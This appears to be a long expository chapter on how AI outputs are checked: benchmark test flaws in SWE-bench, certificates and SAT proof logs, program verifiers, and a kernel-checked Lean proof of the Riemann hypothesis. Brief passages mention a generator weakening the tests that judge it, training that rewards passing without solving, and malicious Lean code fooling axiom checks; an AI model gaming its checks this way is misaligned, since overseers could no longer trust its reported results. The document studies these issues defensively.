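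In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran further tests on patches by three agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model look for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, and it found some for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. These differences are not always errors, because two correct fixes can differ on cases the issue doesn't mention. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 percent of passing patches are wrong.

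Stronger tests found more errors in patches that had already passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. They had GPT-5 write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place. An earlier method of adding tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so a low measured error rate may only mean that the tests were weak.

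In one task, the agent had to change how a program passes on a database password. The original test tried only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but would fail on a password entered as a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords, so the specification is arguably also at fault. Many of the other errors were less debatable. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

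Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would turn down about half of the AI patches that had passed.

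Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. The result does show that a passing patch often still needed work before anyone could use it.

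### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test proves a fault only if the test itself is right, and many benchmark tests check for things the task did not specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features missing from the description.

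One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool display type information from Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the request, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to fix a program that crashes when someone enters a year outside the permitted range. The test requires the fixed program to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the request either, and none of 15 attempts passed.

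The 138 tasks were among the hardest for o3, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16 percent of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent.

A model may pass a coding task's tests because it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added it.

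OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named such weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, and AI agents did so in 4.1 percent. The best models had scored 80.3 percent. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks.

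METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. That is 3.7 percent of tasks, but with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent. The sample was also not limited to the tasks models find hardest, where over-strict tests are probably more common because they are one reason models fail.

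Adding tests can make this problem worse. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that 53 of the 500 sets required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these by hand before calculating the 19.8 percent. If the 53 tasks are left out, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent of the original total. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains that over-strict tests are harder to find than weak ones because a patch that fails may simply be wrong, whereas a wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so its author has to check that the new version accepts correct patches and still rejects wrong ones.

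One set of tests can contain both kinds of error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a set of tests for software that AI agents had rebuilt. Of these, 24 caused the tests to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. On one task, a minimal program could pass without solving the differential equations the task was about. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but no one could tell this from their scores alone.

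### When a model writes the tests

Suppose the model that wrote the leap-year function also writes its tests, and wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. The expected answer for 1900 will be "yes", so the faulty function will pass the test and a correct one would fail. The comparison is still mechanical, but the expected answer depends on the model's judgement, so the model is now part of the trusted base. Having a different model write the tests may help, though the evidence on shared errors suggests that it will sometimes misinterpret the request in the same way. A model may also produce the expected answers by running the code and recording its output. Such tests can detect later changes, but they provide no evidence that the original code was correct.

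A common safeguard is to require that a new test fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes useless tests that met this requirement. One model-written test imported a function that existed only in the repaired version. On the faulty code, the test stopped at the import, before checking any behavior, so its failure did not show that it could detect the bug.

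*Mutation testing* is more demanding. Researchers put a deliberate fault in each of several copies of a correct program and count how many copies the tests reject. *GameEngineBench* (2026) uses this method to evaluate the tests in its game software benchmark. The method gives a false acceptance rate for the faults the researchers thought of, which may be easier to detect than those a capable model produces.

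Tests written by models are not necessarily worse than tests written by people. *AuraForge* (2026) analyzes 179 wrong verdicts by tests that check whether a patch removes a security flaw. The human-written tests rejected 106 sound patches and accepted 30 unsound ones, while the model-written tests rejected 18 sound patches and accepted 25 unsound ones. These are counts rather than error rates, but the model-written tests were clearly better at avoiding false rejections. Half of their 18 false rejections came from time or memory limits that even the developers' own fix exceeded on some runs.

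In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent hides a bug in a program and writes a test for it, and another agent tries to repair the program. Two of the researchers inspected 50 repairs that had failed the hidden test. They judged that 45 had left the bug in place, three were valid and two were unclear. An estimated 6 percent of failed repairs were therefore valid, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 16.2 percent. The researchers did not inspect repairs that passed as part of this check, so it does not measure how often the test accepts a faulty repair.

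A test written by a model is easiest to trust when it exposes a fault, because a reader can confirm the fault directly from the input and the wrong output, just as they can confirm a critic's specific objection. The agents in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) wrote tests for 74 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder and found wrong programs that the site had accepted. One of the researchers checked a sample of these findings and overturned none.

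The generator should not be able to edit the tests that decide whether its work passes, since it could then weaken them. Even with fixed tests, training can reward the generator for passing them without solving the task. People can reduce their reliance on the generator by reading the tests, which are often much simpler than the code. Someone who could not review a 5,000-line calendar program can still notice that a test wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. Noticing that no test covers 1900 is harder, because the reader has to think of the missing case.

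## Solvers, certificates and proofs about programs

A checker can sometimes cover every possible case without trying each one. It may receive a *certificate*, extra data that makes an answer easy to confirm, or reason about all of a program's inputs at once. Either way, the guarantee is exact relative to the specification.

### Certificates for yes and for no

In a graph coloring problem, any two points joined by a line must have different colors. Suppose five points, A to E, are joined by the lines A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E, and an AI system claims that three colors are enough. It colors A and D red, B and E green, and C blue. This coloring serves as a certificate for the claim, because a checker can verify it by comparing the colors at the two ends of each of the six lines, regardless of how the system found the coloring.

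As in the student housing example, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. There are about 5 × 10^47 ways to assign three colors to 100 points. But if none of the lines cross, there can be at most 294 lines, so the checker makes at most 294 comparisons.

The claim that two colors are *not* enough needs a different kind of certificate. A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for settings of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Let *a* be true if A is red and false if it is green, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. The lines among A, B and C then give six clauses:

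1. *a* or *b*
2. not *a* or not *b*
3. *b* or *c*
4. not *b* or not *c*
5. *a* or *c*
6. not *a* or not *c*

If the solver finds a setting that satisfies all six, anyone can check it. But a bare report that no such setting exists leaves nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out. The solver can instead write a proof log. In a format called LRAT, each step adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it:

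| Step | New clause | Clauses to use, in order | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | *a* | 1, 4, 5 | If *a* were false, 1 would make *b* true, 4 would make *c* false, and 5 would fail |
| 8 | contradiction | 7, 2, 3, 6 | *a* is true, so 2 makes *b* false, 3 makes *c* true, and 6 fails |

This log and the three-color solution together prove that three is the smallest number of colors that works. Any claim that a solution is the best possible needs both the solution and a proof that nothing better exists.

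The log checker follows the listed clauses and never searches, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. The logs can be enormous because they may record much of the solver's search. The largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes. They are worth having because solvers contain errors. Philipp found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that sometimes reported "no solution" for a problem that had one. A user who accepts only answers with a valid log will reject such a false answer and be left with no answer to the problem.

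Plans also serve as their own certificates. In *STRIPS*, a standard formal language for planning, every action has preconditions and effects. Suppose block A sits on block B, a robot arm can hold one block at a time, and the goal is to have B on A. The plan is to lift A, put it on the table, pick up B, and put B on A. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state, confirms each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and checks that the final state meets the goal. If the plan omits putting A on the table, the validator rejects it when it reaches "pick up B", because the arm is still holding A. The validator's work grows with the length of the plan, and some planning problems have only extremely long solutions.

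### GPT-4 as its own checker

Puzzles with exact checkers let researchers measure how much a model gains from criticizing its own answers. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 problems for each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. It also had to color small graphs and solve planning problems in Blocksworld, which resembles the robot arm example. The fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same structure as Blocksworld but uses misleading names, such as an action called "succumb".

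The researchers had GPT-4 answer each problem once, then asked it in a separate query to judge its own answer. If it objected, they returned the criticism along with the earlier attempts and asked again, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4 as the judge: an algebra program for Game of 24, a loop over the graph's edges for coloring, and the plan validator VAL for Blocksworld. The feedback ranged from just "wrong" to a full list of errors. Finally, the researchers gave no feedback and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

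| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judging itself | Sound verifier with feedback | Sound verifier, no feedback, 15 attempts | Sound verifier, no feedback, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four tasks when it judged its own work, mainly because it rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, then usually replaced them with worse answers. Its false acceptance rates on these two tasks were only 6.5 and 0.5 percent, so it would have seemed an excellent judge to anyone who measured only false acceptances. On ordinary Blocksworld, where self-criticism did help, it rejected 15 percent of correct plans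 and accepted 19 percent of wrong ones.

Repeating the question without feedback achieved at least about 60 percent of the best gain on every task. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one. Feedback still helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 scored 87 percent when told the first error in its plan, compared with 68 percent for the same number of attempts without feedback. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table could be due to chance.

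The scores are weak evidence about current models. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, used its own checks to select nearly perfect competition proofs, so self-criticism no longer has to make performance collapse. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) gives some newer support for the finding about feedback. It used VAL on plan-revision tasks and found that exact feedback occasionally rescued a nearly correct plan but was not reliable beyond that. The sound verifier's advantage doesn't depend on the model's age. These verifiers accept every correct answer and no wrong one, so adding them can't turn a correct first answer into a failure.

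### Correct relative to which constraints?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose building planning systems around this division of labor. In their *LLM-Modulo* framework, a language model suggests plans and external verifiers check them against explicit models of the task. The system sends any problems they find back to the language model until a plan passes every verifier or the budget runs out. The language model can also help people write the task models.

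Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the framework on four kinds of scheduling. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8 to 24 percent on travel itineraries, 3 to 40 percent on multi-city trips, 49 to 60 percent on arranging to meet friends, and 56 to 83 percent on finding a time in people's calendars. They describe every output of such a system as "guaranteed correct", but the verifiers guarantee less than that phrase suggests.

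In the task about meeting friends, the goal is to meet as many as possible in one day. Apart from a format check, the only verifier checks that each meeting is feasible. In one example, the model planned to meet Ashley in a park at 9:25, but she would not arrive until 9:30, and the verifier correctly rejected the plan. The verifier, as Gundawar and colleagues describe it, would have accepted a plan that left Ashley out. To rule that out, it would also need a proof that no feasible schedule includes more friends, like the proof that two colors were not enough.

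The verifiers in all four tasks came from the benchmarks' own grading code. A pass therefore means that a plan satisfies the constraints the benchmark's programmers encoded, and they sometimes encoded the wrong ones. The original calendar grader assumed that each problem had a single correct answer. Some had several, so Gundawar and colleagues changed the code so that it wouldn't reject valid meeting times.

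They also had GPT-4 Turbo write verifiers, which, after minor corrections, worked as well as the benchmark's own. This would make the framework much easier to extend to new tasks. But, as with model-written tests, the model then becomes part of the trusted base. If it omits a constraint from a verifier, the system can consistently accept plans that violate that constraint.

The guarantee also doesn't mean the system will find an answer. Even with the verifiers, GPT-4o failed on three-quarters of the travel requests. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, and a system that reports it has no valid itinerary is more useful than one that books an impossible trip.

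### Proving a small program correct

Someone who wants to verify a program must cover all its inputs, which may be infinite in number. The usual method is to state what the program assumes and what it promises, then prove that the promise follows. This function divides *a* by *b* through repeated subtraction, and should return the quotient *q* and the remainder *r*:

```
divide(a, b):
    requires a >= 0 and b > 0
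    ensures  a == q*b + r and 0 <= r < b
    q = 0
    r = a
    while r >= b:
        invariant a == q*b + r and r >= 0
        q = q + 1
        r = r - b
    return q, r
```

The "requires" line is the *precondition*, which the caller must satisfy. The "ensures" line is the *postcondition*, which must hold when the function returns. The *loop invariant* is a statement that must be true before the first round of the loop and after every round. For 17 divided by 5, (*q*, *r*) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and 17 = 5*q* + *r* holds each time.

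Three facts are enough to prove the postcondition for every allowed input:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because *a* = 0 × *b* + *a*, and the precondition says that *a* is not negative.
2. Each round preserves it. If *a* = *qb* + *r* and *r* ≥ *b*, then *a* = (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*), and *r* − *b* is not negative.
3. When the loop stops, *r* is less than *b*. Combined with the invariant, this is exactly the postcondition.

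The loop must also stop eventually. It does, because *r* falls by at least 1 in each round and never goes below zero.

A *program verifier* generates these facts from the code and passes them to an *SMT solver* to prove automatically. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic and other kinds of data. For the second fact, the solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy the invariant and *r* ≥ *b* but break the invariant after one more round. If it proves that none exist, the fact holds for all whole numbers. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both work this way.

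If the programmer had written "while r > b" by mistake, dividing 17 by 5 would still give the right answer, as would any other division that leaves a remainder. But the third fact would fail, and the solver could return the counterexample *a* = 6, *b* = 3, *q* = 1, *r* = 3, where the loop stops too early and leaves a remainder of 3.

Verifiers also reject some correct programs. If the invariant were only *r* ≥ 0, it would be true but too weak to prove the postcondition, and the verifier would reject a correct function. Finding strong enough invariants is a large part of the work of verification. The solver may also run out of time, and no algorithm can settle every question about every program.

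A pass depends on the solver being right when it reports that no counterexample exists. Philipp removed much of this dependence by having AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend z3 so that it writes certificates, and build verified programs that check them. These programs accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to the solver for 20 Rust projects. Checking took about as long as the original verification. The projects were the checkers themselves and small examples written for Verus, so other code may need kinds of reasoning that the certificates do not yet cover. The specifications and the first stages of Verus's translation from Rust must still be trusted.

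### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

For decades the main obstacle to this kind of verification was the labor it required. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C correct had taken about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that work went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), later proofs extended the guarantee to security properties, including limits on how information can flow through the system.

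AI agents have since verified another kernel at a much lower cost. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V processors. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus cloud computer rental. People wrote 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. The two projects' costs aren't directly comparable, because they proved different things about different kernels and the $3,000 excludes salaries. Still, writing about 60 short prompts a day is far less human work than writing the proofs by hand.

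In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean, where a proof usually has to spell out more of the reasoning. The comparison between languages is rough because each had a different mix of tasks. On an older test that asked only for Dafny proofs, the best score rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

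*VeriContest* (May 2026), a set of about 1,000 programming competition problems in Rust, made proofs look like the bottleneck. The best model wrote correct code from the description for 97.5 percent of the problems, but when given both the code and the specification, it produced a proof that Verus accepted for only 13.8 percent. For the whole task, starting from the description alone, the figure was 6.8 percent.

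By October, AI agents had proved the benchmark's solutions correct for every problem. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Much cheaper models also did well. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its lowest effort setting, proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

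These agents could read Lean's error messages and submit up to 40 versions of each proof, while the models in the original study had a single attempt. To separate the effect of the newer model from that of revision, the researchers also had Opus 5.5 write ordinary Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest published solutions. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Both the newer model and being able to revise seem to have made a large difference, although Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs during training.

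The Lean proofs apply to the translated specifications, so the translation has to be right too. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications. For another 211, an AI agent reviewed the specification or its answer and found no errors. The remaining 138 belonged to groups from which the agent reviewed only a sample.

Competition problems are short and come with an exact definition of correctness. *Vero* (2026) covers larger projects and gives credit only if an agent proves every specification in a software repository. Partial scores could be misleading, because an agent might prove the easy specifications but not the one its code violates.

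Passing verification can also mean very little if the specification is weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs that a tool then converts to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but only 5.3 percent of those had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had confirmed that the code would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that it returned the right answer. The model was following its prompt, which included an example with no postcondition.

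Real postconditions can be wrong or incomplete as well. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by AI agents, for which a verifier proved 49,280 conditions. One encoder still worked for only one of its possible settings, and a procedure for deriving encryption keys passed every proof even though its parts were in the wrong order.

### What the 4/δ bound covers

When a model and a verifier work in a loop, someone has to decide how many attempts to pay for. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for this. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and getting the SMT solver to accept the result. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability *δ*, and a failed attempt leads to another try at the same stage. One stage then takes 1/*δ* attempts on average, so all four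 take

1/*δ* + 1/*δ* + 1/*δ* + 1/*δ* = 4/*δ*

For *δ* = 0.5, the average is eight attempts. By the theorem, the loop also finishes with probability 1 whenever *δ* is above zero, and very long runs are exponentially unlikely.

The bound therefore applies only to the number of attempts. It doesn't limit running time, since one attempt may take seconds and another a day. It also doesn't show that the result is correct, because "Verified" is only the name of the final state in the model. If the verifier had an error or the specification were empty, the formula would be the same, and the loop would probably finish sooner. The meaning of a pass depends on the verifier. For example, *bounded model checking*, one of the methods that Dantas and colleagues discuss, follows each program loop only up to a fixed number of iterations. A pass covers longer runs only if the tool adds a further argument.

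Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the bound. In each trial, a program drew random numbers from the probability distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up, without using a language model or a verifier. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. The results confirm the arithmetic but are no evidence that real systems behave as the theorem assumes. The researchers list tests with real models as future work.

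The assumption that *δ* stays fixed may be wrong. If the language model writes a program that compiles but gives wrong answers, repeating the last stage should never succeed, and the four-stage model doesn't allow going back to rewrite the code. Tasks also differ in difficulty. In Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the puzzles in one attempt. If every attempt at every puzzle had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved about 54 percent within 15 attempts, but it solved 28 percent.

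These differences matter for anyone using the formula to set a budget. Suppose half of all tasks have *δ* = 0.9 and the other half have *δ* = 0.1. With the average *δ* of 0.5, the formula gives eight attempts per task, but the true average is about 22. A limit of 16 attempts, twice the formula's estimate, would cut off 93 percent of the harder tasks before they finished.

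## How a proof checker establishes a theorem

The log checker for the coloring problem confirmed one kind of claim, that no setting of some yes-or-no variables works. A *proof assistant* applies the same method to mathematics in general. A person or an AI model may find the proof by any means, and a small program checks every step. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, although none of them had read it.

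### A two-line theorem

A formal proof starts from *axioms*, statements accepted without proof, and proceeds by *inference rules*, which determine when one statement follows from others. For example, one rule derives "*q*" from "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*". The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so a program can apply them without knowing what *p* and *q* mean.

Lean, the proof assistant behind most AI-written formal proofs, stores each proof as a data object called a *term*. The following theorem says that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

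```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line contains the statement. Here *p* and *q* are any two propositions, ∧ means "and", *h* is the assumption that both are true, and the conclusion comes after the last single colon. The second line is the proof, which joins the right half of *h* to the left half.

A part of Lean called the *elaborator* expands this source code into a complete term and fills in everything the author left out:

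```
fun p q h => And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The *kernel*, a much smaller program, then works out what each part of the term proves:

| Part of the term | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `h` | *p* and *q*, by assumption |
| `And.right p q h` | *q* |
| `And.left p q h` | *p* |
| `And.intro q p (...) (...)` | *q* and *p* |
| The whole term | For any *p* and *q*, if *p* and *q*, then *q* and *p* |

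The last row matches the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had swapped the two halves, `And.intro q p` would have received a proof of *p* where it needs a proof of *q*, and the kernel would have rejected the term. The kernel checks longer proofs the same way, but they also use earlier theorems by name and may require it to calculate, for instance to confirm that 2 + 2 = 4.

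Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. People and models seldom write terms by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that build part of a term, for example by simplifying an equation. A tactic may have a bug, the elaborator may fill a gap wrongly, or a language model may guess wrong. Each of these errors produces a faulty term, which the kernel rejects. The trusted base for the proof therefore includes the kernel but none of these other programs. However, the kernel cannot check that the theorem's statement is the one the author had in mind.

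### Gaps and axioms

Authors often want to work on one part of a proof while leaving another part blank. For this purpose Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which closes any goal. The following line compiles, though Lean prints a warning:

```
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The placeholder uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. The kernel is correct to accept the line, because the Riemann hypothesis does follow from that axiom. A reader therefore needs to know which axioms a proof uses.

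The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It starts from the theorem's term and looks up every theorem and definition that the term mentions, then everything those mention, and so on until nothing is left. For the theorem about *p* and *q*, it finds no axioms. If the theorem depends on a lemma that contains `sorry`, even one thousands of files away, `sorryAx` appears in the list.

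Most modern mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection, without specifying which. Together they imply that every proposition is either true or false.

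The listing is enough if the author is trying to write a valid proof, but not if the author is trying to mislead, because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and those programs could interfere with the copy of Lean that prints the list. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For that group it recommends *comparator*, a tool that checks the finished proof against a statement the user supplies separately.

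### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Its formal statement was in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts Mathlib at over two million lines of carefully curated code.

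In Mathlib, `RiemannHypothesis` is the statement that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function (`riemannZeta`) is zero has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on).

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code, made with Claude, that end in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Four more theorems extend the result to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. No paper accompanied the code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking it the same day and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

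Sutherland first compiled the code, and all 175,187 modules (separate Lean files) compiled without errors. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This comparison was necessary because an altered copy of Mathlib could have given the name `riemannZeta` to an easier function.

The axiom listing came next and showed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so no "sorry" remained in their proofs. Sutherland also had Lean's kernel recheck every compiled module, which guards against code that adds a theorem during compilation without sending it to the kernel. The kernel accepted all 175,187.

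These checks did not show whether the theorem named `riemannHypothesis` actually stated the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers therefore prepared a *challenge file*, which imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with "sorry" in place of each proof. Comparator checks that each theorem has the same statement in the challenge file and the finished proof, including the definitions it relies on. A proof that changed the meaning of "zeta" somewhere in the 17 million lines would fail this check. Comparator also confirms that the proof uses only axioms from an approved list, then runs one or more kernels on it. By 22:05 UTC on the first day, the proof had passed the statement and axiom checks, and comparator was still running the kernels. A second tool, the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, had matched all five statements.

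The remaining checks used an *export* of the proof, a plain list of terms that takes up 61.6 gigabytes. An export contains no programs, so malicious code in the source cannot affect a checker that reads the export. Independent checkers are useful because a kernel can contain a bug. One of them, nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, after checking 1,468,418 declarations (theorems, definitions and the like).

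Some runs ended without a verdict, but none of the checkers found a wrong step. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A checker can thus fail to accept a correct proof because the proof is too large or uses a feature the checker does not support.

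Sutherland ran the checks using Claude Code, an AI agent from the same company as the model behind the proof. The agent only started programs whose results other people could reproduce. The shared company would be a concern if the agent had judged the proof itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports the same results from a separate run at the University of Waterloo, including acceptance by nanoda.

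On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct and expressed "full confidence" in them. The certification follows four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed eight days before the release, in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. By November 21, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.

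The certification may have been premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that that kernel's runs on the export were unfinished on the morning of November 22. The gap was small, because the official kernel had accepted every module separately. It narrowed further with a shorter proof of the same five theorems, posted on November 25. Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on this proof, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it.

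If AI critics had examined the 1,468,418 declarations one by one, a tiny chance of missing an error in each could have added up to a large chance of missing at least one. A correct kernel misses no errors, so checking more declarations takes longer but doesn't make a missed error more likely.

### Searching with a checker that cannot be fooled

A sound checker also changes how an AI system can look for proofs. In Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues' *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), researchers mostly at Google DeepMind tested this on problems that nobody had solved. The simplest version of their system alternates a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Lean:

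1. The model receives a Lean file with the target theorem and "sorry" in place of the proof. Markers show which parts of the file it may edit.
2. It edits the file, perhaps adding intermediate lemmas with a "sorry" of their own.
3. Lean compiles the file. If there is an error, the model reads the message and tries again.
4. If a "sorry" remains when the session ends, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the file becomes the starting point for the next session.

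The search succeeds when the file compiles with no "sorry" left and a final check confirms that the statement is unchanged. Many copies of this loop can run in parallel without communicating.

The researchers used a more elaborate version for their main test, one that kept a shared collection of partial proofs, had a cheaper model rank them, and could pass individual lemmas to AlphaProof, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs. They ran it on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). People still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original questions.

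One of the nine problems is about sums of two numbers, where the first uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second uses only those digits in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether such sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N* once *N* is large. The system proved that they do not. In an example run, AlphaProof proved three lemmas but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The language model split that lemma into simpler ones, and AlphaProof then proved all of them.

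Dividing a problem like this is safe because Lean also checks that the pieces together prove the original claim. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes this as a new way to do mathematics, in which contributors solve small parts of a problem and reassemble them with confidence.

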